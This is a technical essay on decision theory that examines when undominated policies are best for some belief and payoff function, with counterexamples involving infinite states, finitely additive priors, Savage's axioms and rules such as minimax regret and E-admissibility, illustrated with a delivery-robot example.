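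But the supporting belief then loses most of its meaning. In the average above, each state has probability 1/2. Suppose we multiply all payoffs for an occupied building by 2.5 and all payoffs for an empty one by 0.625, and change the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. Every product of probability and payoff stays the same, so choices among policies can't distinguish the two descriptions. An observer who allows state-dependent payoffs can explain *f*, but can't infer how likely the owners think it is that the building is occupied.

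With one payoff function for all states, the expected payoff of *f* lies between the payoff of a broken parcel for certain and that of an hour's blockage for certain, so any policy better than both is also better than *f*. State-dependent payoffs also break this rule. With the averaged payoffs above, a broken parcel in both states earns 5.5, as does an hour's blockage in both states, and *g*₁ earns 6, but *f* earns 10. An owner who thinks that the outcomes already include everything that matters should keep the rule and reject these payoffs.

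With finitely many states and outcomes, Börgers's theorem gives a test for whether a policy is best for some belief and a single payoff function. Every increasing payoff function ranks all the outcomes, possibly with ties, so one can fill the gaps in the ranking in every consistent way and check for inherent dominance under each completed ranking. A policy is best for some belief and payoff function exactly when it survives this check under at least one completed ranking.

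In the robot example, there are six ways to complete the ranking without ties, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ each weakly dominate *f* in five of them. The exception for *g*₁ is the ranking that puts both blocked-door outcomes above both parcel outcomes, and the exception for *g*₂ is the one that puts both parcel outcomes above both blocked-door outcomes. So at least one of the two dominates *f* under each completed ranking, and this remains true when ties are allowed. The owners can therefore reject *f* before they decide how the two kinds of harm compare, provided they accept that there is a single right comparison for both states. Dominance over the partial ranking does not rule out *f*, because no single policy dominates *f* under every completed ranking.

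### A complete ranking with lotteries in each state

The same failure occurs even when the ranking has no gaps, if the attitude to risk is unknown and policies lead to lotteries within states. In another constructed example, everyone agrees that an on-time parcel is better than a late one and a late one is better than a broken one. An on-time parcel has a payoff of 1, a broken parcel has a payoff of 0, and a late parcel has an unknown payoff *t* between them.

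| Policy | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | *t* | 0.5 |
| *g*₁ | *t* | 0.9*t* + 0.1 |
| *g*₂ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| *g*₃ | 0.9*t* + 0.1 | 0 |
| *g*₄ | 0 | 0.6 |

An entry of 0.5 or 0.6 is the expected payoff of a gamble between an on-time and a broken parcel. An entry of 0.9*t* + 0.1 comes from a parcel that is usually late but on time one time in ten. If both states are possible, *f* does at least as well as *g*₁ only if *t* is at most 4/9, and at least as well as *g*₂ only if *t* is at least 0.6, so one of them is always better than *f*. If only one state is possible, *g*₃ or *g*₄ is better. No mixture dominates *f* either. When *t* is close to 1, any weight on *g*₂ or *g*₄ lowers the payoff in state 1. With no weight on those two, any weight on *g*₁ or *g*₃ lowers the payoff in state 2 when *t* is close to 0.

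Börgers's theorem does not cover this case because each policy's outcome is random within a state, with known odds. If the owners include the result of each gamble in the state, each policy again has one definite outcome per state and the theorem applies. But they must then treat the odds of each gamble as uncertain, as well as the state.

### Games that last one turn

*Let's look for coherence theorems*, an online essay, considers a player who faces a hidden state and outcomes that are only partially ordered. It tests the conjecture that every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some belief and some utility function that is the same in all states. The essay refutes the general conjecture with a guessing game that has infinitely many states, but says that the complete class theorem can be used to prove it for games lasting one turn.

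That remark is too strong for partially ordered outcomes. Wald's complete class theorem starts from known payoffs, but here we have only a ranking with gaps. The five policies for the occupied or empty building form a one-turn game with two states. In that game *f* is undominated, but no belief paired with a single utility function makes it maximise expected utility. The essay leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns. This example shows that the conjecture fails for such games, because a one-turn game is one of them.

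If the ranking is complete and there are finitely many states and outcomes, the conjecture is true, even for longer games. A strategy for a whole game is a single policy that leads to one outcome in each state, so the proof with powers of ε applies unchanged. That proof supports the strategy as judged at the start of play. Guarino also requires the strategy to be best given the player's revised belief at each decision point that it allows the player to reach, with one payoff function for the whole game. He proves that a strategy meets this requirement exactly when it passes a version of Börgers's test adapted to those decision points. His payoff function must also be the same in every state, and for state-dependent preferences he refers readers to 2016 work by Simon Grant and colleagues.

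## Infinitely many policies, states or stakes

The theorems so far all assume that something is finite, usually the number of policies, states or alternatives. Without that assumption, an undominated policy may not be best for any belief or payoff function, and a policy that is best for some belief may be dominated.

### The guessing game

In the guessing game from *Let's look for coherence theorems*, the hidden state is a whole number. A player who refuses to play gets the outcome 0. A player who accepts chooses INCREMENT or STOP at each turn, and their guess is the number of times they chose INCREMENT before stopping. The rules assign a fixed guess to a player who never stops. If the guess equals the hidden number, the outcome is −1, and otherwise it is +1. These numbers only rank the outcomes, so +1 could stand for getting a biscuit and −1 for dying.

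No single guess dominates refusing, because a guess of *k* loses if the hidden number is *k*. But refusing is never best. Suppose that winning is better than refusing by *a* and losing is worse by *b*, both positive, and that the player gives each number *k* probability *q*(*k*). The lead of guess *k* over refusing is

*a*(1 − *q*(*k*)) − *b* *q*(*k*) = *a* − (*a* + *b*)*q*(*k*).

This is positive whenever *q*(*k*) is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). Only finitely many numbers can have a probability at least that high, since probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Every other number is a better choice than refusing.

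With only *N* possible numbers, refusing can be best, for example when all *N* are equally likely and losing is at least *N* − 1 times as bad as winning is good. The larger *N* is, the worse a loss has to be, and with infinitely many numbers no finite loss is bad enough.

The essay points out that play in this game stops eventually but has no fixed limit on its length. The number of possible guesses matters more than the length, because the same argument would apply to a one-turn game in which the player could name a number. So limiting the number of turns rules out the counterexample only if each turn also offers finitely many actions.

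One reader of the essay objected that dominance is too strict, since refusing counts as undominated merely because a guess might lose, however good the odds. The author replied that the test can't assume there are odds, because the theorem was supposed to establish that. Randomising gives the player known odds without requiring any belief about the hidden number.

### Guessing at random

The essay compares refusing only with single guesses. The following calculation, which is not in the essay, adds mixtures. Let a win be worth 1, refusing 0 and a loss −*M*, so that a loss is *M* times as bad as a win is good. The player picks one of *K* numbers, each with probability 1/*K*. If the hidden number is one of the *K*, the expected payoff is

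(*K* − 1)/*K* − *M*/*K* = 1 − (*M* + 1)/*K*.

If the hidden number is not among the *K* numbers, the player is sure to win 1. When *K* is above *M* + 1, the expected payoff is positive in every state, so the mixture strictly dominates refusing. For example, if *M* is 9, picking among 11 numbers gives an expected payoff of at least 1/11 whatever the hidden number is.

If *M* is unknown but has a known upper bound, a large enough *K* works for every possible *M*. If *M* has no known upper bound, no mixture dominates refusing. Any mixture that ever guesses gives some number *k* a positive probability *p*. If the hidden number is *k*, the mixture's expected payoff is at most (1 − *p*) − *Mp*, which is negative when *M* is above (1 − *p*)/*p*. For example, the mixture of 11 numbers does worse than refusing in some states if *M* is above 10.

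So for each *M* some mixture beats refusing, but no single mixture does so for every *M*. The essay's game specifies only how the outcomes rank, so *M* is unbounded and the counterexample still holds when players can randomise. A player with a definite payoff function has a definite *M* and should not refuse. An observer who knows only the ranking can conclude that refusing is a mistake for any player who maximises expected payoff, but can't name one alternative that is sure to be better.

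### A continuous range of policies

In the guessing game, a player who gives every number a positive probability has no best policy, because for any guess there is a less likely number. Carroll gives an example in which a best policy always exists but an undominated policy is never best. The example shows that his theorem on plausible payoff functions needs a finite set of alternatives.

The alternatives are the numbers *x* from 0 to 1, which could be speeds of the delivery robot, with 0 for standing still. The payoff is *ax* − *bx*², where *a* and *b* may be any positive numbers. The benefit *ax* is proportional to speed and the harm *bx*² to its square, and the owners don't know the size of either. The plausible set is convex and relatively open, as the theorem requires.

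Standing still is undominated. Any other policy, including a random choice of speed, has a positive average speed and a positive average squared speed. If *a* is small enough relative to *b*, that policy's expected payoff is negative, while standing still earns 0. But standing still is never best, because for any given *a* and *b*, the robot would earn a positive payoff at every speed above 0 and below *a*/*b*.

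This happens because the set of lotteries is curved. The payoff depends only on the averages of *x* and *x*², so each lottery can be drawn as a point with these two coordinates. The points for definite speeds form a curve that starts at the origin, where the robot stands still, and is tangent to the horizontal axis there. Moving directly right from the origin would raise the average of *x* without raising the average of *x*², which would be an improvement for every plausible payoff function. No lottery does this, but very low speeds come arbitrarily close to that direction. Carroll's proof requires a line through the origin with all the lotteries on one side and the rightward direction strictly on the other. Such a line would exist if the set had finitely many flat faces, but here the curve is tangent to the rightward direction, so no such line exists.

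The problem would disappear if the robot's motor had only finitely many settings. With settings 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, for example, standing still is best whenever *a*/*b* is at most 0.1. The problem would also disappear if the owners considered it possible that speed has no benefit, since standing still is best when *a* is 0.

### Limits of Bayesian rules

Statistical problems often have infinitely many states, because the unknown quantity could be any number on a line. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) points out that the close match between undominated rules and Bayesian rules, which are best for some prior belief, already fails to hold in such problems.

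In a standard example, a sensor takes one reading *X* of an unknown length θ. The reading is θ plus an error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent must estimate θ, and its loss is the squared difference between its estimate and θ. The risk is the average loss for a given θ. Reporting *X* itself has a risk of 1 for every θ.

An agent whose belief about θ is normal with mean 0 and variance τ² does best to report *wX*, where *w* = τ²/(τ² + 1). This moves the reading towards 0, and its risk is *w*² + (1 − *w*)²θ². For τ = 3, *w* is 0.9 and the risk is 0.81 + 0.01θ², which is below 1 when θ is within about 4.36 of zero and above 1 beyond that. As τ grows, *w* approaches 1 and the rule approaches reporting *X*.

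No belief makes reporting *X* best. With normal errors of variance 1, the best estimate after a reading *x* is *x* plus the slope, at *x*, of the logarithm of the density the agent assigned to readings beforehand. The best estimate would always equal *x* only if that density were constant over the whole real line, but then it would integrate to zero or infinity instead of 1.

Yet no rule weakly dominates reporting *X*. Suppose some rule had a risk of at most 1 everywhere and below 1 somewhere. Risk varies continuously with θ here, so the rule would be better than *X* by at least some fixed amount on a short interval. Under the normal belief with a large τ, that interval has probability roughly proportional to 1/τ, so the rule's average advantage would be at least a positive constant times 1/τ. But the best rule for that belief has an average risk of τ²/(τ² + 1), which improves on *X* by only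 1/(τ² + 1). For large enough τ, this is less than the advantage the supposed rule would have, so no such rule exists.

This way of proving that a rule is undominated is called Blyth's method. *X* need not be exactly best for any belief if it comes close enough to best for a sequence of beliefs. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* proves that a version of the method with infinitely small quantities works for every undominated rule and no others.

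*Bayes with No Shame* states the general result that, under standard conditions, every undominated rule is either Bayesian or, like reporting *X*, a pointwise limit of Bayesian rules. Limits are unnecessary in some infinite problems. According to a theorem in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models*, for every rule there is a Bayesian rule at least as good in every state if the set of states is compact, risk varies continuously with the state, and the set of achievable risks contains its lower edge. For example, the set of states is compact if the agent knows that θ lies between −10 and 10. Reporting *X* is then dominated, because replacing any reading above 10 by 10, and any below −10 by −10, always brings the estimate closer to θ.

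### Stein's example

A rule can be dominated even if it is a limit of Bayesian rules. Charles Stein discovered this in the 1950s by considering several estimates at once. Suppose the agent must estimate *d* unrelated lengths from one reading of each, with independent errors as before, and loses the sum of the squared mistakes. Reporting all the readings unchanged has a risk of *d* and is still the limit of the rules that multiply every reading by *w*. But if *d* is 3 or more, another rule has a lower risk in every state.

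Let |*X*|² be the sum of the squares of the readings. The better rule multiplies every reading by 1 − *s*/|*X*|², for a fixed positive number *s*. To find its risk, one uses a fact about normal errors called Stein's lemma. If *g* is a suitable function of the readings, the average of the error in reading *i* times *g* equals the average slope of *g* in the direction of reading *i*. Applying this to each reading gives a risk of

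*d* − [2*s*(*d* − 2) − *s*²] · E(1/|*X*|²),

where E stands for the average over possible readings. With *d* at 3 or more, the bracket is positive for any *s* between 0 and 2(*d* − 2), and it is largest at *s* = *d* − 2. With one or two lengths it is never positive, so the formula gives no improvement.

If the true lengths are all 0, the risk falls from 3 to 2 when there are three lengths and from 10 to 2 when there are ten. The advantage shrinks as the true lengths get further from 0, but it never disappears. For three lengths whose squares add up to 100, it is about 0.01.

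Random errors add *d* to the expected value of |*X*|², so the list of readings tends to be further from zero than the list of true lengths. Moving the whole list towards zero corrects some of this. The improvement is in the total loss, and the estimate of a single length may get worse. An agent that cares about only one length therefore has no reason to use the rule. The improved rule is itself dominated. When |*X*|² is below *s*, it reverses the sign of every reading, and reporting 0 in those cases does better.

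The proof by Blyth's method fails here because a rule can do better than the raw readings in a small region of three-dimensional space without exceeding the largest average improvement possible under the normal belief. As τ grows, the region's probability under that belief shrinks roughly like 1/τ³, while the limit on average improvement shrinks only like 1/τ².

Statisticians sometimes describe reporting *X* as the best rule for an "improper" prior, one that spreads equal weight along the whole line and so has an infinite total. The same calculation works in any number of dimensions, so in three or more it recommends a dominated rule. Heath and Sudderth (1978), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, warn that a rule derived from an improper prior can even fail to be extended admissible, meaning that some other rule beats it by at least a fixed amount in every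 state. In Stein's example, reporting *X* is still extended admissible, because the advantage of the rule that dominates it shrinks towards zero.

### Beliefs that are only finitely additive

Heath and Sudderth study a different way to make sense of equal weight everywhere, using finitely additive probabilities. A probability is finitely additive if, for any finite number of events that don't overlap, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. It is countably additive if this also holds for any infinite sequence of such events, as most work in probability assumes.

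*Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) describes a finitely additive belief that is "uniform" over the positive whole numbers. It comes from giving the numbers from 1 to *n* equal probabilities and letting *n* grow. The even numbers end up with probability 1/2, the multiples of 7 with 1/7 and the powers of 2 with 0. Each single number also has probability 0, although it is certain that one of them will occur.

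Such beliefs restore much of the link between undominated and best rules. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* proves that when risks are bounded, every undominated rule is best for some finitely additive prior. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* proves complete class theorems that assume only that losses are bounded below, but these theorems allow both the priors and the agent's own randomising to be finitely additive.

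In the guessing game, a finitely additive belief does not make refusing best, since only finitely many numbers can have a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) or more. Finitely additive randomising does change the result, because a player who could pick a number "uniformly" from all the whole numbers would match the hidden number with probability 0. The expected payoff would be 1 in every state for every *M*, so this policy would dominate refusing even when the stakes have no bound. However, it's unclear how anyone could follow it, because on the usual countably additive account of chance, a device that is sure to print a whole number must print some particular number with positive probability.

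### Ties between dominated and dominating acts

Finite additivity also has a drawback that affects one of the best-known foundations of expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a belief and a payoff function from an agent's preferences. The agent compares acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's seven postulates, the agent ranks acts by expected payoff.

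Savage required preferences over every such act, so every set of states must have a probability. His postulates also imply that the agent can divide any event into parts in any proportion. A single state can't be divided, so its probability is 0. If there are countably many states (one can list them in a sequence), the probability can't be countably additive, because an infinite sum of zeros is 0, not 1.

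With more states than that, the answer depends on the axioms of set theory. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker 1993) shows that countable additivity is impossible given the continuum hypothesis, that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Without that hypothesis, a countably additive probability on every set of states might exist, but nobody could construct it.

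An act that pays 1/*n* in state *n* is better in every state than one that always pays 0. But for any positive number ε, the first act pays more than ε in only finitely many states, and under Stinchcombe's uniform belief those states together have probability 0. Its expected payoff is therefore at most ε for every positive ε, so it is 0. The two acts tie, and the dominated act maximises expected payoff when they are the only options.

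*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, an online essay, extends this from one belief to all of them. It assumes that the outcomes form an interval of real numbers. If there are countably many states, then every preference that satisfies Savage's postulates has such a tie. The same holds for larger sets of states under the axiom of constructibility, an assumption about set theory that implies the continuum hypothesis. The proof has three steps:

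- Find an event *E* that has positive probability but consists of pieces *E*₁, *E*₂, … that each have probability 0. When the states are countable, the pieces can be the single states.
- Take an act that pays a fixed amount *x* in every state. Improve it slightly on *E*, paying *x*ₙ on piece *E*ₙ, where each *x*ₙ is above *x* and the payoffs of the *x*ₙ fall towards that of *x*.
- The gain on the first *N* pieces adds nothing to the expected payoff, because those pieces together have probability 0. The gain on the rest is at most the difference in payoff between the next *x*ₙ and *x*. This is as small as one likes for large *N*, so the total gain is 0.

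In a finite problem, an agent can avoid such ties by giving every state a positive probability. Savage's agent can't do this.

The severity of the failure depends on the menu. In *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, Wakker (1993) proves that the agent never strictly prefers a dominated act. He also proves that ties like this never arise between acts with finitely many possible outcomes, so an agent that can distinguish only finitely many outcomes avoids them. Stinchcombe adds that the dominance in his example is slight, since the better act has probability 0 of exceeding the other by more than any given positive amount.

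He considers some other consequences of finite additivity more serious, including a series of bets devised by Ernest Adams in 1962. Suppose that the agent gives state *n* probability 1/2^(*n*+1), so that the single states account for half the total, and spreads the other half according to the uniform belief. Bet *n* pays 1/2^(*n*+1) for certain and loses 0.8 if state *n* occurs. Each bet has a positive expected payoff, and so does any finite collection of them. But an agent that accepts every bet collects 0.5 in total and loses 0.8 in whichever state occurs, a sure loss of 0.3. This happens only if the agent judges the infinitely many bets one at a time. If it compares complete policies, it will see that accepting all the bets has an expected payoff of −0.3 and will decline.

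The usual solution is to leave some sets of states without probabilities. The agent assigns probabilities only to events in a σ-algebra, a collection that contains the complement of each of its events and the union of any sequence of them. Savage accepted that his derivation works on a σ-algebra. In 1964 Villegas found a condition on preferences that makes the probability countably additive, and Arrow used it in 1965 to present a countably additive version of Savage's theorem.

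Under countable additivity, an act has a strictly higher expected payoff than another if it is better throughout an event with positive probability and no worse elsewhere. To show this, we can divide the event according to whether the gain is above 1, between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on. At least one of these parts must have positive probability, or the whole event would have probability 0. The gain on that part is above some fixed positive amount, so it raises the expected payoff. However, this approach excludes acts that depend on events without a probability.

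Stinchcombe proposes keeping the original acts but adding states. He treats a finitely additive belief as an incomplete description of a countably additive one on a larger set of states. The two acts that tied in his example give the same outcome in the added states, which together have probability 1. The better act is then better only on an event with probability 0, so a tie is reasonable. The added states may have peculiar properties, and some sets of them have no defined probability.

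*Savage Without Monotonicity* lists several ways to block the ties, including requiring countable additivity, adding dominance as an axiom, and limiting the states, acts or outcomes. It concludes more broadly that separating an agent's beliefs from its tastes does not guarantee that the agent respects dominance. The mathematics is convincing on this point, but it gives no reason to prefer a dominated act. It shows that two acts can tie in expected payoff even when one dominates the other.

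### Small doubts about other players' payoffs

Limits also matter in finite games. Game theorists sometimes predict play by deleting every player's weakly dominated strategies, then repeatedly doing the same in the smaller game that remains. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, show that most of these deletions are justified only if the players have no doubt about each other's payoffs. With even slight doubts, rationality justifies only one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones.

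The following constructed game shows the difference. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Left weakly dominates Right for the column player, since Left always gives 1 and Right gives 0 against Down. After Right is deleted, Up weakly dominates Down for the row player, because they tie against Left and Up is better against Centre. A second round of weak deletion would therefore remove Down.

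Now suppose the row player thinks there is a 1% chance that the column player has different payoffs and would therefore choose Right, and only a 0.1% chance that the column player chooses Centre. Down is then the better choice, because it gains 1 against Right and loses 1 against Centre. This remains true however small the two probabilities become, as long as Centre is less likely than Right. But if Down's payoff against Left were only 0.9, Down would be strictly dominated once Right was eliminated. A 1% chance of gaining 1 would not make up for losing at least 0.1 the rest of the time.

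Dekel and Fudenberg's general model has the same structure. Each player knows their own payoffs and is almost certain that the others are "sane" types, whose payoffs are those of the original game. With a small probability, a player is instead a "crazy" type with different payoffs. A strategy survives one round of weak deletion and then repeated strict deletion exactly when it is the limit of strategies that survive repeated weak deletion in games where these doubts shrink to zero.

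The proof that all these strategies survive uses crazy types, who are indifferent between all outcomes. No strategy of an indifferent player is dominated, so the other players can always assign a small probability to each of that player's strategies. These small probabilities can break the ties that weak dominance relies on, but they can't reverse strict dominance, because the better strategy is ahead by a definite margin.

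The difference matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. If two players know they will play three rounds, repeated weak deletion removes cooperation from the last round, then the second, then the first. Cooperation in the second round survives Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure. In their example, one player has a small chance of being a type that cooperates in the first two rounds, and in the third if the other player cooperated in the second. A player who sees cooperation in the first round may suspect that the other is this type, and it can then be worth cooperating in the second round to gain cooperation in the third.

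Their result holds even if the players disagree about how likely each kind of doubt is, but it assumes that sane players have exactly the payoffs in the original game. If those payoffs may also be slightly wrong, more strategies can survive, including any that would survive after arbitrarily small changes to the payoffs.

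## Choosing among the undominated policies

Dominance eliminates only C from the robot's possible policies, so the owners must still choose among A, B and D without knowing *c*. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but the rules don't all select the same policy for the robot.

### Four rules, four answers

Maximin picks the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. For convenience, we include the ends of the range of *c*. Every policy that breaks anything does worst at *c* = 4, where B earns 4 and D earns 2, so maximin picks B. Mixing any other policy into B lowers its worst case. Maximax picks the policy with the highest best-case payoff, which is A with 7 at *c* = 1. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* compares versions of both rules for sets of probabilities with several other rules.

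Owners who treat every value of *c* as equally likely can compare averages instead. Payoffs are linear in *c*, so each policy's average is its payoff at *c* = 2.5, the middle of the range. D has the highest average, 4.25, against 4 for B and 2.5 for A.

Minimax regret looks at how much a choice could cost compared with the best choice for the true value of *c*. *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* defines the greatest regret of a policy *x* as

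*R*(*x*) = max over *k* of [max over *y* of *u*(*y*, *k*) − *u*(*x*, *k*)],

where *y* ranges over the menu and *k* over the cases left open. The rule picks the policy with the smallest *R*. Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 in a discussion of Wald's work. For the robot, the best available payoff is 7 at *c* = 1 (from A) and 4 at *c* = 4 (from B). D falls short by 0.5 at the first value and by 2 at the second. Regret is a convex function of *c* here, so it is greatest at one end of the range, and D's greatest regret is 2.

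A mixture does better. If the robot follows D with probability *p* and B otherwise, its regret is 3 − 2.5*p* at *c* = 1 and 2*p* at *c* = 4. Both equal 4/3 when *p* = 2/3.

| Policy | Worst case | Best case | Average | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 7 | 2.5 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | −0.4 | 4.4 | 2 | 4.4 |
| D | 2 | 6.5 | 4.25 | 2 |
| D with probability 2/3, otherwise B | 2.67 | 5.67 | 4.17 | 1.33 |

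No other mixture has a lower maximum regret. If *c* = 1 has weight 4/9 and *c* = 4 has weight 5/9, the best available payoff averages 16/3, but no policy averages more than 4. Every mixture therefore has an average regret of at least 4/3, and its maximum regret can't be lower than its average.

A well-known oddity of minimax regret is that its choice can depend on policies it doesn't use. If the owners remove A from the menu, the best payoff at *c* = 1 falls from 7 to 6.5, and the least-regret mixture follows D with probability 5/9 instead of 2/3, even though the old mixture is still available and the payoffs of B and D haven't changed. Removing C has no such effect, because regret is measured against the best available payoff, and a dominated policy never raises that.

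### Rules that need a common scale

Unlike dominance, all four rules compare payoffs at one value of *c* with payoffs at another. This difference matters when the payoff function itself is unknown.

For any fixed *c*, the zero point and the unit of payoff are arbitrary. Suppose the owners treat three breakages per shift as normal and credit the robot with *c* for each breakage it avoids. The payoff becomes deliveries plus *c* times (3 − breakages), which only moves the zero point by an amount that depends on *c*. The payoffs are now 10 for A whatever *c* is, 4 + 3*c* for B and 8 + 1.5*c* for D. Their worst cases are 10, 7 and 9.5, so maximin picks A, which it ranked last before.

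That change does not affect regret, since regret is a difference between two payoffs at the same *c*. But regret depends on the unit. If the owners count in breakages instead of deliveries, they divide every payoff by *c*, and D's regret becomes 0.5 at both ends of the range. The least-regret choice is then D alone, with no B mixed in. Averages also depend on the unit. With *c* evenly spread, owners who count in breakages choose as if *c* were about 2.2 instead of 2.5, though D has the highest average either way.

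Dominance and potential optimality give the same answers under all these descriptions. Narrowing the choice further requires a judgement about how a unit of payoff under one value of *c* compares with a unit under another. This comparison is easier if *c* depends on an unknown state. For example, if the robot may be carrying books or glassware and the owners know how bad each kind of breakage is, one payoff function covers both states and puts their payoffs on the same scale.

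### Maximality and E-admissibility

An agent without a settled view might ask only which policies are acceptable. Maximality rejects a policy only if a single rival beats it under every belief or payoff function in the set, while E-admissibility (E for expectation) rejects every policy that is best under none of them.

On the menu A, B, C, maximality therefore keeps C and E-admissibility rejects it. If mixtures count as rivals, maximality rejects C as well.

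*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) uses an example with the same payoffs as the first T/M/B table. The options are two opposite bets and a certain 0.4, and the probability of the first state may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Maximality accepts all three options. E-admissibility rejects only the certain 0.4. Maximin, which here compares lowest expected payoffs, accepts only the certain 0.4, because either bet's expected payoff could be as low as 0.25.

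Sure-loss arguments give no reason to prefer one of the three rules to another. A bet is favourable under a rule if the rule permits only taking the bet when the alternative is not betting. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under each rule, no finite collection of favourable bets adds up to a loss in every state.

Isaac Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends E-admissibility with two examples. In the first, each of two bets wins 55 in one state and loses 45 in the other, with the states reversed between the bets, and refusing both pays 0. The agent treats every probability for the states as permissible. Whatever the probability, one of the bets has an expected payoff of at least 5, so refusing is never best. In the second example, each bet wins 45 and loses 55, so refusing is best when the states are about equally likely. All three options are maximal in both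 examples, because no option has a higher expected payoff than another at every probability. Levi objects that maximality depends only on which option in each pair has the higher expected payoff, and ignores the sizes of those payoffs. He compares choosing an option that no permissible probability makes best to accepting a proposition one has already ruled out.

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book defends maximality, answered that the two rules agree if the agent can also randomise. Levi replies that menus rarely contain every mixture, and that if they always did, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. This second point seems less damaging than he suggests, because anyone with a coin can turn a choice between two options into a larger one, and an observer who wants to study the smaller choice can forbid coin tosses.

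The disagreement is therefore about agents who can't randomise. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, sides with maximality. He sees no reason why a choice from one menu should depend on what the agent would reject from a larger menu it doesn't have. He also endorses a consistency principle that E-admissibility violates. If an option is acceptable against each of two alternatives separately, it should be acceptable when both are available. C beats A at some values of *c* and B at others, so E-admissibility accepts C against either one alone but rejects it when both are available.

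Levi accepts this consequence. On his view, an agent that chooses an E-admissible option judges only that it is best on some view the agent has not ruled out, not that it is best overall. C no longer meets that standard once both rivals are present. The reply is coherent, but it won't persuade someone who wants protection against error. With the certain 0.4 and the two bets, an agent without a coin gets the highest worst-case payoff and the smallest maximum regret by taking the certain option. An agent with a coin no longer has those reasons to take it, because a fair toss between the bets is worth 0.5 in both states.

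Levi allows for caution at a second stage, when the agent chooses among the E-admissible options. The agent may use maximin, picking an option with the highest minimum expected payoff, or some other tie-breaker. On the menu A, B, C, maximin at this stage would mean choosing B. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin instead apply maximin to the whole menu, so in Levi's first example the agent should refuse both bets.

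Maximality and E-admissibility are both weak requirements. Bradley suggests that a rule that only forbids dominated acts may be too permissive, and describes bets on a coin of unknown bias. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays slightly more than £1 if the next ten tosses all do. If the second pays £1.01, it is worth more than the first only if the coin's chance of heads is above about 99.89%. But both rules allow the second bet if the agent can't rule out a coin that always lands heads.

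### When mixtures do not close the gap

According to Schervish and colleagues, Walley proved that the two rules agree when the menu contains all mixtures and the set of probabilities is convex and closed. Schervish and colleagues extend this to open convex sets when the menu consists of finitely many options and their mixtures. The robot's range of *c* is open and it has finitely many basic options, so the analogous result for payoffs applies, as Carroll's theorem also implies.

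Their counterexample uses a set that is neither open nor closed. There are three states and three options:

- the first pays 0.2 in every state;
- the second pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise;
- the third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states.

All three options are worth 0.2 if the states have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The set of beliefs is a triangle with part of one edge missing, and this belief is the end point of the missing part. Because the set excludes this belief, the third option is never best. But no mixture of the first two is strictly better than the third throughout the set. Any mixture that includes the second option does worse than the third at some beliefs near the missing part, and the first option alone only ties with the third along the rest of that edge.

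Restoring that one belief makes the third option E-admissible, but the option is maximal with or without that belief. The example depends on maximality ruling out only strictly dominated options. The first option is never worse than the third under the beliefs in the set and is usually better, so a version of maximality that also ruled out weakly dominated options would exclude the third. Under that version, if the menu includes all mixtures, Cheng and Börgers's theorems imply that every surviving option is E-admissible for any convex set of beliefs.

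### Before and after the draw

Before the robot draws between A and B, the half-half mixture of the two is better than C at every *c*. But the owners already know that whichever policy it draws will be worse than C at some values of *c*.

An agent that is free to reconsider after the draw may lose the advantage. Suppose it would keep B but switch to C after drawing A. Its actual plan is then an equal mixture of B and C, which does worse than C when *c* is below 1.25. So the argument against C works only for an agent that can commit to the result of the draw, or that treats its earlier plan as a reason to carry on. An agent with a settled value of *c* never has this problem, since it never needs to randomise.

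A fair objection to randomising is that some agents cannot commit to a draw. A robot that makes the draw and acts on it without consulting anyone can commit, but owners who review the plan each morning may not be able to. The draw must also be independent of the unknown state, because a device that happened to choose the losing bet in each state would earn 0, however fair it looked.

Repetition makes the advantage easier to defend. The owners could run A one day and B the next instead of drawing at random. Their average totals over the two days would be 14 deliveries and 3 breakages, compared with 12 deliveries and 3.2 breakages from running C twice. These totals are better for every *c*, provided the owners complete both days. After a single draw, they have run only A or B, and at some values of *c* they would have done better with C.

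### Acceptable choices that combine badly

Randomising can also do harm. A and B are both undominated, but on the full menu D beats their 50-50 mixture by 1 at every *c*. Owners who take "acceptable" to mean that they can pick at random may therefore choose a policy that is not best on any view of *c*.

The same loss can occur without a coin. Suppose the owners will have to choose either between A and D or between B and D, and each menu is equally likely. They could pick A from the first menu, since it is best when *c* is below 4/3, and B from the second, since it is best when *c* is above 8/3. Each choice is acceptable on its own, but the first relies on a low *c* and the second on a high *c*. Together they have an expected payoff of 7 − 1.5*c*, which is lower than the 8 − 1.5*c* from picking D from both menus.

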